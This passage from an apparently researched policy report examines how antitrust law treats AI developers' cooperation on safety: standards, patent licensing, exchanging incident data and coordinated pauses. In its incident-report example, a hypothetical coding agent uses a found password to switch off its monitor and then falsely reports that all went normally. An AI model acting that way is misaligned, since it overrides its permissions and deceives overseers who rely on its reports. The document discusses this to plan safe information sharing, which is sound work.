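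The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. It writes voluntary guidance and tests models in cooperation with their developers. Developers that try to persuade a government body face less antitrust risk than the steel companies did, because antitrust law generally protects petitioning the government. That protection might not cover a private agreement to adopt whatever the agency recommends. Because the agency has no commercial interest in which model does best, it is also well suited to settling disputes about tests.

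Developers of AI agents often use open software projects in place of formal standards. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members in October, less than a year after its launch, and NIST had recently joined. Its projects include the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to connect to outside tools and data. New contributions to the protocol come under the Apache 2.0 licence, through which contributors give everyone a free licence to any of their patents that cover their contributions. Anyone who sues over patents in the software loses that licence. The terms are clearer than FRAND because the price is zero, but they bind only companies that contribute. A member that attended meetings but contributed nothing could still own a patent covering the protocol and charge for its use, so a free software licence does not replace a disclosure rule.

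Safety tools may develop in the same way. In September 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which also hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, announced that the Open Secure AI Alliance had joined it to build shared defences.

*Allied Tube* could become relevant to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Suppose a committee proposed that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. Companies that keep their models on their own servers could comply easily, but an open-weight developer could not recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The safety argument for the requirement is serious, as it was for keeping plastic out of tall buildings, but the companies with the most votes might also gain customers from the rule. Their legal position would be much stronger if the committee had given open-weight developers seats, published its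 evidence and considered narrower rules, such as one that covered only the most capable models.

### Royalty-free or FRAND terms for a safety technique

FRAND terms suit companies that sell something, since they can pass the royalty on to their customers. An open-weight developer that gives its model away has no sales income from it to cover the royalty. A royalty of half a cent per download would cost it $1 million for 200 million downloads, and it could not count the copies that users made for each other. Some free software licences also rule out royalties. The GPL, which covers Linux, forbids distributing a program if a patent licence would require the recipients to pay for passing it on. If a standard safeguard carried even a small royalty, some open-weight developers would probably leave it out, although their models may need it most because nobody monitors how people use them.

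Royalty-free terms remove the argument over what royalty is reasonable and give users no reason to hold out for a lower price. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops standards for web pages, has used them since 2004. Companies that join one of its working groups agree to license essential patents for free, but they can exclude a particular patent by saying so within a set period after the first draft. The group can then design the standard to avoid that patent.

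The main drawback of royalty-free terms is that they give inventors less reason to take part. A large AI developer loses little, because it earns its money from its models and would probably receive small royalties anyway. A start-up whose only product is a better filter could lose its whole business, so it might stay out of the committee, and then no promise would bind it. A standards body could let such a company charge commercial developers a capped royalty, announced before the vote, but require a free licence for anyone who gives a model away. A cloud company that sold access to a free model would pay the royalty like any other seller. The licence should still count as non-discriminatory if the same rule applies to everyone in each group, though a court might have to confirm this.

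Committees can often avoid the choice by standardising the result instead of the method. A standard could require a model to refuse 99% of dangerous requests in a given test and answer 99% of harmless ones, and leave each developer to decide how. No patent on a particular filter would then be essential, and the start-up could sell its filter in competition with others. The boiler code worked this way until two committee members interpreted it as if it banned a competitor's design. It specified when the fuel had to stop, not how the device should work. This approach depends on a good test with secret questions. It also does little for a small developer that cannot build a filter good enough to pass. A published design with free patents would help that developer more, even if larger companies could use something better.

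## Competition law on exchanging safety data

A standard can take years to write, but a warning about a new jailbreak is most useful on the day somebody discovers it. Developers therefore have to send such information to each other directly, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum do. This exchange can break competition law even if the companies never agree on prices, because a company that knows its rivals' plans may compete less hard.

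### How shared information weakens competition

*United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned 18 makers of cardboard boxes that exchanged price information. Together they accounted for about 90% of shipments in the southeastern United States. A company would ask a competitor what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, and the competitor usually answered, expecting the same in return. The companies had not agreed to charge the same prices, and any of them could stop answering.

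To see how sharing prices might do harm, suppose a box maker wants to win a customer who pays a competitor $100 for a batch of boxes. If it has to guess the competitor's price, it might bid $90 to be sure of winning, but if it can ask, it will bid $99 or $100. The competitor also has less reason to cut its own price, because its rivals will match the cut as soon as they hear of it.

The Court held that the exchange violated Section 1 because it had kept prices within a narrow range, even though prices were falling and the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51. Justice Fortas, who agreed with the result, pointed to evidence that sharp price cuts had sometimes followed when companies stopped exchanging prices. Justice Marshall dissented, partly because anyone with $50,000 to $75,000 could start making boxes and undercut the existing companies. The leading AI developers could not use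 that argument, since a new competitor would need billions of dollars.

The same reasoning covers information other than selling prices. Roberta Todd, a former Exxon employee, sued 14 oil companies that employed 80% to 90% of the industry's workforce. She alleged that they had held down salaries by sharing detailed figures on what they paid. A consulting firm compiled the figures, but a company could get data on as few as three competitors at a time. Company staff also met at least three times a year to discuss current and future salary budgets. A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (Sotomayor, 2001). The court held only that Todd's allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

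Sotomayor, who later joined the Supreme Court, explained that courts judge information exchanges under the rule of reason, since sharing information can also make a market more competitive. Courts look first at the market, because an exchange is more likely to harm competition if a few companies hold most of the market and sell products that are easy to compare. They then look at the information itself. Current prices are riskier to share than old ones, and future plans are riskier still. Figures for identifiable companies are riskier than industry averages, and secret data are riskier than published data, which customers can use to bargain. Frequent meetings to discuss the figures add to the risk.

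Recent evidence of the harm comes from a case against Agri Stats, which collected data from meat processors and sent them reports on each other's prices, costs and output. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes weekly reports with data only 6 to 13 days old. Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to supermarkets or restaurants. The department's economist estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% when processors stopped taking part, and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. No court tested these estimates, because the case settled in May 2026. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) notes that the trial would have been the first in decades in a federal enforcement case about information exchange.

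Under the proposed settlement, Agri Stats would have to stop reporting prices to competing processors, give them only data that are at least 45 days old on average, and offer most of its reports to any buyer. The Justice Department also warned that when companies learn their competitors' best production methods, the weaker ones improve, but all of them have less reason to invest in new methods that others will quickly copy. AI developers could likewise have less reason to invest in new safety techniques if they had to share every new safeguard immediately.

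A single conversation between competitors can break EU competition law. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice considered a meeting at which five Dutch mobile operators had discussed cutting their payments to dealers. The Court held that one meeting could be enough for a concerted practice, and that judges may presume companies use what they learn from competitors. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, that presumption can apply even to a company that only received the information, unless it clearly objected. If an OpenAI researcher mentions a launch date in a message about a jailbreak, the recipient at Anthropic should reply in writing that Anthropic does not want such information.

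### The safe harbours that disappeared

In the 1990s, the two US antitrust agencies issued a health care policy, since withdrawn by the DOJ, under which they would not normally challenge an exchange of price or wage data if it met certain conditions. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each figure, and none could account for more than 25% of it. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements Including Guidance on Information Sharing Among Competitors* explains that businesses in every sector had come to rely on these rules.

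The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, calling it "overly permissive" on information sharing, and the FTC withdrew it that July. Companies can still treat the old conditions as sensible precautions, but meeting them no longer guarantees anything. The leading AI developers would have struggled to meet them. For example, if five developers had pooled their accident rates and weighted them by number of users, one with 40% of the users would have exceeded the 25% limit.

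### Which safety data are sensitive

Warnings about attacks are the easiest safety data to share. A rival learns almost nothing about prices or products from a jailbreak prompt or the pattern of requests that a criminal group sends. These warnings are more useful when they are new and very detailed, although those qualities would be alarming in a price list. Results from testing a released model, such as those from the exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, are also fairly safe to share.

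Scores for an unreleased model are much more sensitive, because competitors can use them to guess how good the next product will be and when it will arrive. The oil companies in *Todd* had matched their jobs to a set of benchmark jobs at Chevron, and Sotomayor thought this made it easier to coordinate salaries for work that would otherwise have been hard to compare. Shared evaluations could similarly make it easier for AI developers to coordinate, by putting all their models on one scale.

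Training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model, also gives a good idea of what a developer is about to sell. Delaying the release of this figure by 45 days would not help much, because training and testing a large model can take months. The Justice Department similarly says that when companies renew contracts only once or twice a year, data several months old can still describe the current market. The amount a safeguard adds to the cost of each answer is also sensitive, because rivals can use costs to help predict prices.

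Felstead names planned release dates and prices as examples of information that could turn a safety exchange into a way of softening competition. The aims of safety and competition law conflict most directly over release dates. If two developers each know the other will not launch before September, both can spend another month testing. People worried about a race between developers would welcome the extra month, but a competition authority could see the loss of pressure as the harm the law is meant to prevent.

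### One incident report, field by field

Many incident reports mix harmless facts with sensitive ones. Suppose a developer lets a bank try an unreleased coding agent. The agent finds a password in a log file, uses it to switch off the program that monitors it, and then tells the bank that everything went normally. The developer wants to warn its competitors, and could treat each part of its internal record as follows:

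| Field | Internal record | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | The company's next main model | Remove, and write "a coding agent" | Engineers elsewhere do not need the name |
| Date | 3 March, 14:10 | Aggregate to "first quarter" | The exact date shows how far testing has got |
| Behaviour | The agent used a password to switch off its monitor and hid this | Keep | This is the warning |
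| Instructions | The task, with some of the bank's code | Keep the task and remove the code | Others need the task to reproduce the fault |
| Repair | Passwords moved out of reach, and the monitor moved to a separate machine | Keep | Others can copy it |
| Frequency | 14 of 20,000 sessions | Aggregate to "about 7 in 10,000" | The number of sessions shows how much customers use the product |
| Hacking test score | 71% | Delay until after launch | It shows what the new model can do |
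| Training compute | The exact amount | Remove | It helps rivals predict the product |
| Launch | June, now three weeks late | Remove | It is a business plan |
| Customer | The bank's name and contract | Remove | Rivals could approach the bank |
| Cost | $400,000 in refunds | Aggregate into an annual total for many companies | It reveals the developer's finances |

Another developer could use what remains to look for the same fault and repair it. The delayed score is the main loss, because recipients might want to know how capable an agent has to be before it behaves like this. Someone should also read the finished report as a whole, since details that are harmless separately can together identify a company. If only one developer is testing coding agents with banks, even the word "bank" would identify it. The report should go to the other companies' safety engineers, not to the people who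 plan their launches or set prices.

### The cybersecurity precedent

American companies had the same worries about sharing information on computer attacks, and the government took 15 years to settle them. The first step concerned a programme run by the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for electricity companies. The institute wanted those companies and their suppliers to tell each other about security weaknesses and good practice. It asked the Justice Department for a business review letter and received a favourable one in October 2000. The participants had promised to discuss only physical and computer security, not to discuss prices, purchasing or future products, and not to recommend particular suppliers. The department thought the exchange might even help competition by making security cheaper.

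In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC extended this reasoning to every industry. They said in a joint statement that information about cyber threats is usually technical and very different from information about prices or business plans. Just Security quotes their conclusion that antitrust is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Later that year the department cleared a platform on which companies could report attacks to one another anonymously. But private plaintiffs and the states could still sue, because neither the statement nor the clearance bound them.

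Congress exempted some exchanges of cybersecurity information from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under its antitrust clause, "it shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws" for two or more private entities to exchange or provide "a cyber threat indicator or defensive ...". The clause also covers help with preventing, investigating or mitigating a cybersecurity threat. Companies must act for cybersecurity purposes, and before sharing they must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. Under a separate clause, the Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

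According to Just Security, the Act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer. An engineer who finds a malicious program can send a competitor a description of it without asking a lawyer to weigh how sharing it would affect the market. The CATS Act would copy this approach for AI.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already covers some AI incidents. If thieves try to steal a model from a developer's servers, the developer can warn its rivals under the Act. A prompt that makes a coding agent reveal a customer's password would probably qualify too. But the Act defines a threat as something that could harm the security of a computer system or the information on it, and it excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent may therefore fall outside the Act, because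 it doesn't harm the computer's security. A model that deceives its users without accessing any system it isn't authorized to may also fall outside it.

The Act is also at risk of expiring. As of early December 2026, it is in force but has only days left. Congress gave it a ten-year life, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress extended it that November, but only to 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*). It then lapsed for a few days before a new law extended it to 30 September (Orrick, 2026, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*). A further stopgap moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

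Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include a provision on free speech, so the dispute has little to do with antitrust. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of a defence bill. Until Congress agrees, companies cannot safely base a multi-year sharing arrangement on the Act alone.

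There is little evidence that the Act led companies to share more. The best public figures come from an automated system through which the Department of Homeland Security exchanges threat data with companies and other agencies. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor had stopped using it. Companies may have shared more with each other privately, and nobody publishes figures on that, so the decline does not show that the Act failed. But it suggests that legal protection is not enough if companies find the system unhelpful or do not trust it.

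### Sharing through an independent recipient

Aviation has solved part of the trust problem by having a neutral party collect safety reports. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking pilots to report their own mistakes, but many did not want to report them to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which does not regulate pilots, took over collecting the reports the following year.

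A pilot who lands on the wrong runway can send NASA an account of what happened. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the pilot with questions. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved and return the part of the form with the pilot's name. NASA keeps no copy of the name, so it cannot disclose the name later. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days, the FAA will usually not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA puts the cleaned reports in a public database and sends alerts about urgent hazards to those who can fix them.

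Airlines also pool their data through a programme that MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, runs for the FAA. An airline can compare its record with the industry average but cannot see any other airline's record. This programme is closer to what AI developers need, because the airlines compete with one another.

An independent recipient of AI incident reports could test the reported problems as well as remove names. Suppose Google sends it a new jailbreak. The recipient could try the prompt on every participating developer's models and tell each company only how its own models responded. Anthropic would learn of any weakness in its own models, but not who had found the prompt or whether OpenAI's models had the same weakness.

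An exchange through a third party can still be unlawful. The oil companies used a consulting firm, and Agri Stats was the third party in the meat case. Lawfulness depends on what the third party discloses. WilmerHale explains that the settlement bars Agri Stats from revealing which processors' data it used or how many processors there were. A recipient of AI incident data could adopt the same rule, and could also refuse to accept launch dates and prices.

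Anonymity is harder to achieve with a few AI developers than with thousands of pilots. Suppose the recipient publishes an average rate of six serious agent failures per 10,000 sessions. If only two companies contributed, with equal weight, and one knows that its own rate is four, it can calculate that the other's is eight. With three equally weighted contributors, it would know only that the other two average seven. Written accounts reveal even more, because engineers may recognise a competitor's system from a description of how it works. The recipient could wait until several companies had reported the same kind of failure and describe them together, but that would be too slow for an attack in progress. In an urgent case, it should circulate descriptions of the attack and the repair without saying where they came from.

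### Reports that the law requires

A developer that reports an incident because a statute requires it has not made an agreement with its rivals, so the report itself raises no problem under Section 1. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

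The definition is narrow. It covers injury or death caused by a stolen model or by loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The agent that switched off its monitor might therefore count, but an agent that deleted a customer's files by mistake would not.

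New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Congress could replace the American state rules with a federal one. Mollenkamp, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, describes a draft bill from June 2026 that would send incident reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on the same timetable as California's. State attorneys general could request the reports too. The draft would also extend the 2015 cybersecurity act through fiscal year 2035.

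Other developers do not normally see these reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and officials may share them with other parts of government but have no duty to warn competitors. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined information. An incident from January might therefore become public a year later, without the details an engineer would need to find the same fault. The reports themselves may lack those details, because the state asks mainly for the date, a short plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

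California could make the reports more useful to other developers by asking for the technical cause and the fix, and by sending both to every developer within days. The companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves, and the state could remove the business information before passing on the warning. But the state would need staff who can tell which details are dangerous to circulate, since a precise account of how an agent escaped its monitor could also help someone build an agent that escapes.

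## When a safety agreement limits competition

A developer that receives a rival's warning, or a licence to a rival's patent, still decides for itself what to do with it. Competition law is much stricter when companies also agree on how they will act, such as how safe to make their products or when to release them. An agreement that starts with sharing can later include such promises. The closest precedent for a cross-licence of AI safety techniques is a 1969 case in which the US government accused the country's carmakers of making such promises.

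### The carmakers' smog agreement

In the early 1950s, scientists identified car emissions as a source of Los Angeles smog, and California officials pressed the carmakers to reduce them. In 1955 the companies signed a cross-licence that let each use the others' pollution-control patents without paying royalties and required them to exchange technical data through a committee of their trade association. Real (1973) explains in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that they agreed through this committee not to publish their development work, or offer a finished device to the public, unless all of them consented. Any one company could therefore delay a device that another had ready.

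Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy* recounts a 1964 speech in which S. Smith Griswold, Los Angeles County's chief air pollution officer, attacked the arrangement. He said it had guaranteed that no manufacturer would "break ranks" and start competing on pollution control.

The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their association in January 1969. The department's main example was a device that fed unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. TIME reported that the device cost car buyers $5 to $10 and became standard on the 1963 models. According to the department, the carmakers could have installed it a year earlier but agreed to wait.

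Fifteen states later sued, making much the same allegations. In State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), they alleged that at least some of the carmakers had been willing to fit the device nationwide on their 1962 models. They also alleged that the companies jointly valued outside inventors' patents, and that an inventor who licensed a patent to one company had to offer the others equally good terms. Under those terms, an inventor with a better device could not get the carmakers to bid against each other.

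The carmakers replied that there had been little competition to suppress. In General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), they argued that pollution controls made a car more expensive and affected its performance without making it easier to sell. They also pointed out that they had fitted the crankcase device to new cars in California before the state required it. Their first argument also applies to many AI safeguards, since customers may not pay extra to protect strangers.

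Companies that compete on safety also show regulators what is possible. If one carmaker fits a working device, the others can hardly tell the government that nobody can build one. The Justice Department alleged that car executives had falsely called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that the carmakers added them only because outside firms had developed similar devices. An agreement to adopt safety measures at the same time is harmful partly because it deprives regulators of this evidence.

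The government never proved any of this at trial. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), a grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the two sides then negotiated a settlement for eight months. The companies refused to admit liability because an admission would have helped other plaintiffs claim treble damages. The judge approved the settlement in October 1969 but called the government's theory "novel and unadjudicated". The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed his judgment in March 1970 without giving reasons. The case is therefore good evidence of which agreements the Justice Department will challenge, but not of which ones a court would find unlawful.

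### What the carmakers could still share

The settlement took the form of a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) reprints it in full. It divided the companies' cooperation on pollution controls as follows:

| The carmakers could not agree to | They could still |
|---|---|
| Delay installing a device, or limit each other's choice of date | Share basic research on the causes and effects of emissions |
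| Exchange unpublished results of applied research, including trade secrets | Share methods of testing and measuring devices |
| Cross-license patents they had not yet obtained | License specific existing patents, with a non-exclusive grant-back |
| Restrict publicity about their research | Buy, sell or license specific existing know-how |
| Value outsiders' patents jointly | Make otherwise lawful agreements with carmakers that had no more than 2% of world production |
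| Tell regulators jointly, without written permission, whether or when they could meet a standard | Make any agreement that the Justice Department approved in writing |

The companies also had to leave the 1955 agreement and license the patents it covered, free of charge, to anyone who asked.

Judge Real, who heard later lawsuits over the same conduct, wrote that the cross-licence itself was legal. But a promise to share every future invention for free can weaken the incentive to invent. SAIL's members also license patents to each other without royalties, but they have not announced a joint research committee or any control over each other's releases. If SAIL's licence covers future patents, it could still face the objection the Justice Department raised in 1969.

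The ban on exchanging applied research would have seriously hindered anyone trying to spread a safety technique. The decree set this ban to expire after ten years unless the court extended it. In 1981 the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed to relax the decree. The judge set their agreement aside in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1981) because the department had skipped the public explanation and comments the law required.

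The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dropped the decree's ban on exchanging research and expressly allowed lawful joint research and development. It also let companies cross-license future patents if they sent the Justice Department a copy of the agreement. But the ban on agreeing to delay installation remained until the decree expired in November 1987.

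Antitrust law gave no remedy to people who had breathed the smog. States and cities asked the courts to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to cars they had already sold. Judge Real assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay pollution controls, but he dismissed the claims in 1973 because antitrust remedies exist to restore competition. He attributed the smog to companies competing to sell cars that polluted. The plaintiffs also lost their appeal, in which they conceded that the harm they wanted to repair was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

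### An agreement to do no more than the law requires

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for an agreement about cleaner diesel cars. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. A carmaker can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Injecting more cleans the exhaust better but empties the AdBlue tank sooner. For example, a car with a 16-litre tank that uses one litre every 1,000 kilometres needs a refill after 16,000 kilometres. If it used two litres, it would need a refill after 8,000 kilometres unless the manufacturer found room for a bigger tank.

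Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss exhaust-cleaning technology. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and the distance a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. The companies all had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and the Commission found that these agreements had removed their uncertainty about whether a rival would do so.

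The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the arrangement. All three companies settled and admitted their part in the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. But it treated the arrangement as a restriction by object, so it did not have to prove that anyone would have sold a cleaner car without the agreement.

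The Commission also told the companies that they had acted lawfully in agreeing on a common shape for the AdBlue filler neck, discussing quality standards for the fluid, and developing a software platform together to control the dose. This cooperation made the technology easier to use and left each company free to clean its exhaust as thoroughly as it liked.

AI developers could make the same mistake without mentioning prices. Suppose a regulator requires models to refuse 95% of dangerous requests in a test, and several developers know how to reach 99%. The better filter needs more computing power and makes answers slower. If their engineers agree that 95% is enough for everyone, no developer has to fear that a rival will advertise a safer model. They could, however, lawfully agree on a common format for the test results or write software together to run the test.

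### Can safety justify less competition?

The National Society of Professional Engineers, an American association, had an ethical rule against competitive bidding, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that if engineers competed on price, some would cut corners, and bridges and buildings would become dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and refused to let the society try to prove that competition in engineering was harmful.

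Read broadly, the ruling bars safety from being considered in antitrust analysis at all. The Court did refuse to make an exception for dangerous products, saying that this would amount to repealing the Act. It took a similar view in a 1986 case about dentists in Indiana who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court replied that the dentists could not justify withholding information by predicting that it would lead consumers to make dangerous choices.

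But the engineers' argument was unusual, because their rule could protect the public only by stopping clients from comparing prices, not by improving how anyone built a bridge. The Court rejected the claim that competition itself is too dangerous. It listed safety, quality and durability among the things that competition improves, and it accepted that some professional rules can promote competition. A company can therefore still argue that an agreement made its product better.

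Other courts have accepted improvements in quality as a benefit to competition. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a case about an agreement between universities on financial aid, an appeals court recognised that an agreement can help competition by improving a product so that more people want it. Two developers who shared a better monitoring tool could use this reasoning, because a bank will probably pay more for a coding agent that is less likely to switch off its monitor. They would be competing by offering stronger products, whereas the engineers wanted less competition.

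This reply is weaker if the benefit goes mainly to people who are not customers. Suppose a shared safety standard costs each user $1 a month. For each user, it adds 40 cents of value to the product and prevents $3 of harm to the public from attacks. Society gains $2.40 per user, but an American court might count only the 40 cents and conclude that the standard leaves customers worse off.

European law is somewhat more permissive. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, users' share of a benefit to the wider public also counts if the users substantially overlap with the people who benefit. If users made up half the public in this example, their share would be $1.50, bringing their total benefit to $1.90, more than the $1 cost. The companies would still need evidence for these figures and would have to meet the other conditions of Article 101(3).

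In Europe, an agreement can be a restriction by object even if its purpose is good. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice considered a plan by Irish beef processors to cut their industry's capacity by a quarter, which they said would save it from decline. The Court held that the prohibition applied even if the plan had a legitimate aim, so the processors had to rely on Article 101(3). Developers who agreed to limit their models would probably have to do the same.

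### From sharing a technique to holding back a model

An agreement becomes riskier as it leaves the developers fewer decisions to make for themselves. The following examples run roughly from the safest to the most dangerous:

| What the developers agree | What each can still decide | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| To share a filter's patents and know-how | Whether to use the filter, improve it or build another | Usually lawful if they share only what the filter needs |
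| To use the same safety test | What score to aim for, and when to release | Usually lawful if the test is fair and open |
| To reach at least a minimum score | How far to exceed it, and when to release | Often defensible, but depends on whom it excludes |
| To fix a particular fault before release | Everything except whether to release with the fault | Uncertain |
| To do no better than a set score | Only features unrelated to that score | By-object infringement in the EU, serious risk in the US |
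| To release on the same date, or to stop building larger models | Little that matters to customers | Possible per se violation in the US, by-object infringement in the EU |

An agreement that sets a minimum level of safety is much easier to defend than one that sets a maximum, because companies can still compete to be safer. The 2023 guidelines reflect this in their conditions for standards on sustainability, a term that covers environmental and some social goals. Companies that adopt such a standard must remain free to set themselves a higher one, and they must not force outsiders to follow the agreed standard. If their combined market share exceeds 20%, the standard must also not lead to a significant rise in prices or fall in quality. The leading AI developers would exceed that share, and nobody has tested whether AI safety counts as sustainability.

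Even an agreement on a minimum standard can draw an antitrust investigation. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached a deal with California on emission limits stricter than those the federal government planned. The US Justice Department investigated whether the companies had broken antitrust law. It closed the investigation in February 2020 without taking action, but the companies had spent months answering its questions.

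Companies can also use a quality standard to control prices. During a shortage of durum wheat, American macaroni makers agreed to use a blend of half durum and half cheaper wheat. In 1965 an appeals court ruled that the agreement was price-fixing, because it aimed to reduce demand for durum and so keep its price down. A limit on how much computing power developers may use for a model could similarly hold down the price of chips. The developers would need a safety reason for the exact limit, and evidence that they had not chosen it to save money.

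A minimum safety score can also harm competition. The leading developers could set it so high that only their own expensive safeguards would meet it, and persuade cloud companies not to host models that fail. That could exclude a cheaper rival whose model is safe enough for its purpose. For example, a model that only translates menus might not need the filter for questions about nerve agents that a general chatbot does. The companies could reduce this danger by basing the required score on what a model can do.

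### Coordinated pausing

Delaying a dangerous model may protect the public more than any filter, but a company that delays alone may lose its place to a competitor. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and none did. In 2026 Anthropic's institute wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says such a pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

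Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which AI developers pause work when a model fails a safety test. Suppose a test shows that Google's new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Google would stop working on the model and notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models. Researchers would then investigate the ability and look for a way to control it. Work would resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

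They describe four versions of the scheme, which carry very different legal risks:

1. **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and public criticism is the main penalty for refusing. Felstead sees little antitrust risk, since there is no agreement, but he also expects little benefit from a company pausing by itself.
2. **A pausing agreement.** The developers promise one another to pause under set conditions. Felstead warns that a court could treat this as a bare agreement to restrict output and condemn it under the per se rule.
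3. **A shared auditor.** Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
4. **A legal requirement.** Legislation makes developers run the tests and pause when a model fails. Felstead thinks the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

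Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also help a plaintiff prove the case. Developers would want written conditions, a duty to notify each other, inspections and a penalty for breaking the promise, all of which are evidence of an agreement. If they left the terms vague to reduce the legal risk, they would have less reason to trust each other.

The per se rule might not apply to every pause. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that limits on output are "ordinarily" illegal under that rule. But the Court used the rule of reason in that case because sports teams need some joint rules. AI developers would find it harder to argue that their product could not exist without a pause, since they already sell it. They could argue instead that judges have no experience with temporary pauses triggered by a failed safety test. Felstead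 accepts that a court might be more lenient because of the catastrophic risks, but *Professional Engineers* would still prevent the developers from simply arguing that the race is too dangerous.

Developers could reduce the legal risk by making their pauses independent. For example, OpenAI's contract with the auditor might require OpenAI to pause only if its own model failed. The auditor would keep the results confidential and let each developer resume as soon as it fixed the fault. But if OpenAI refused to sign unless Google did, a plaintiff could argue that the separate contracts were really one agreement between competitors. Independent pauses would also do less to slow a race, because a developer whose model passed could continue while its rival fixed a fault.

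In Europe, Article 101 expressly names agreements that limit or control "technical development". It would therefore be hard to argue that an agreement to stop building larger models falls outside the prohibition. The developers would have to show that the pause was indispensable, and the Commission could ask why they needed to stop all training if the failed test concerned only one ability. A short pause limited to that ability would be easier to defend than an indefinite one.

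Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but doesn't expect one soon. Congress could also protect a private agreement without requiring it, and the CATS Act includes a clause on coordinated delay.

### The subscribers' lawsuit: *Buist v. Anthropic*

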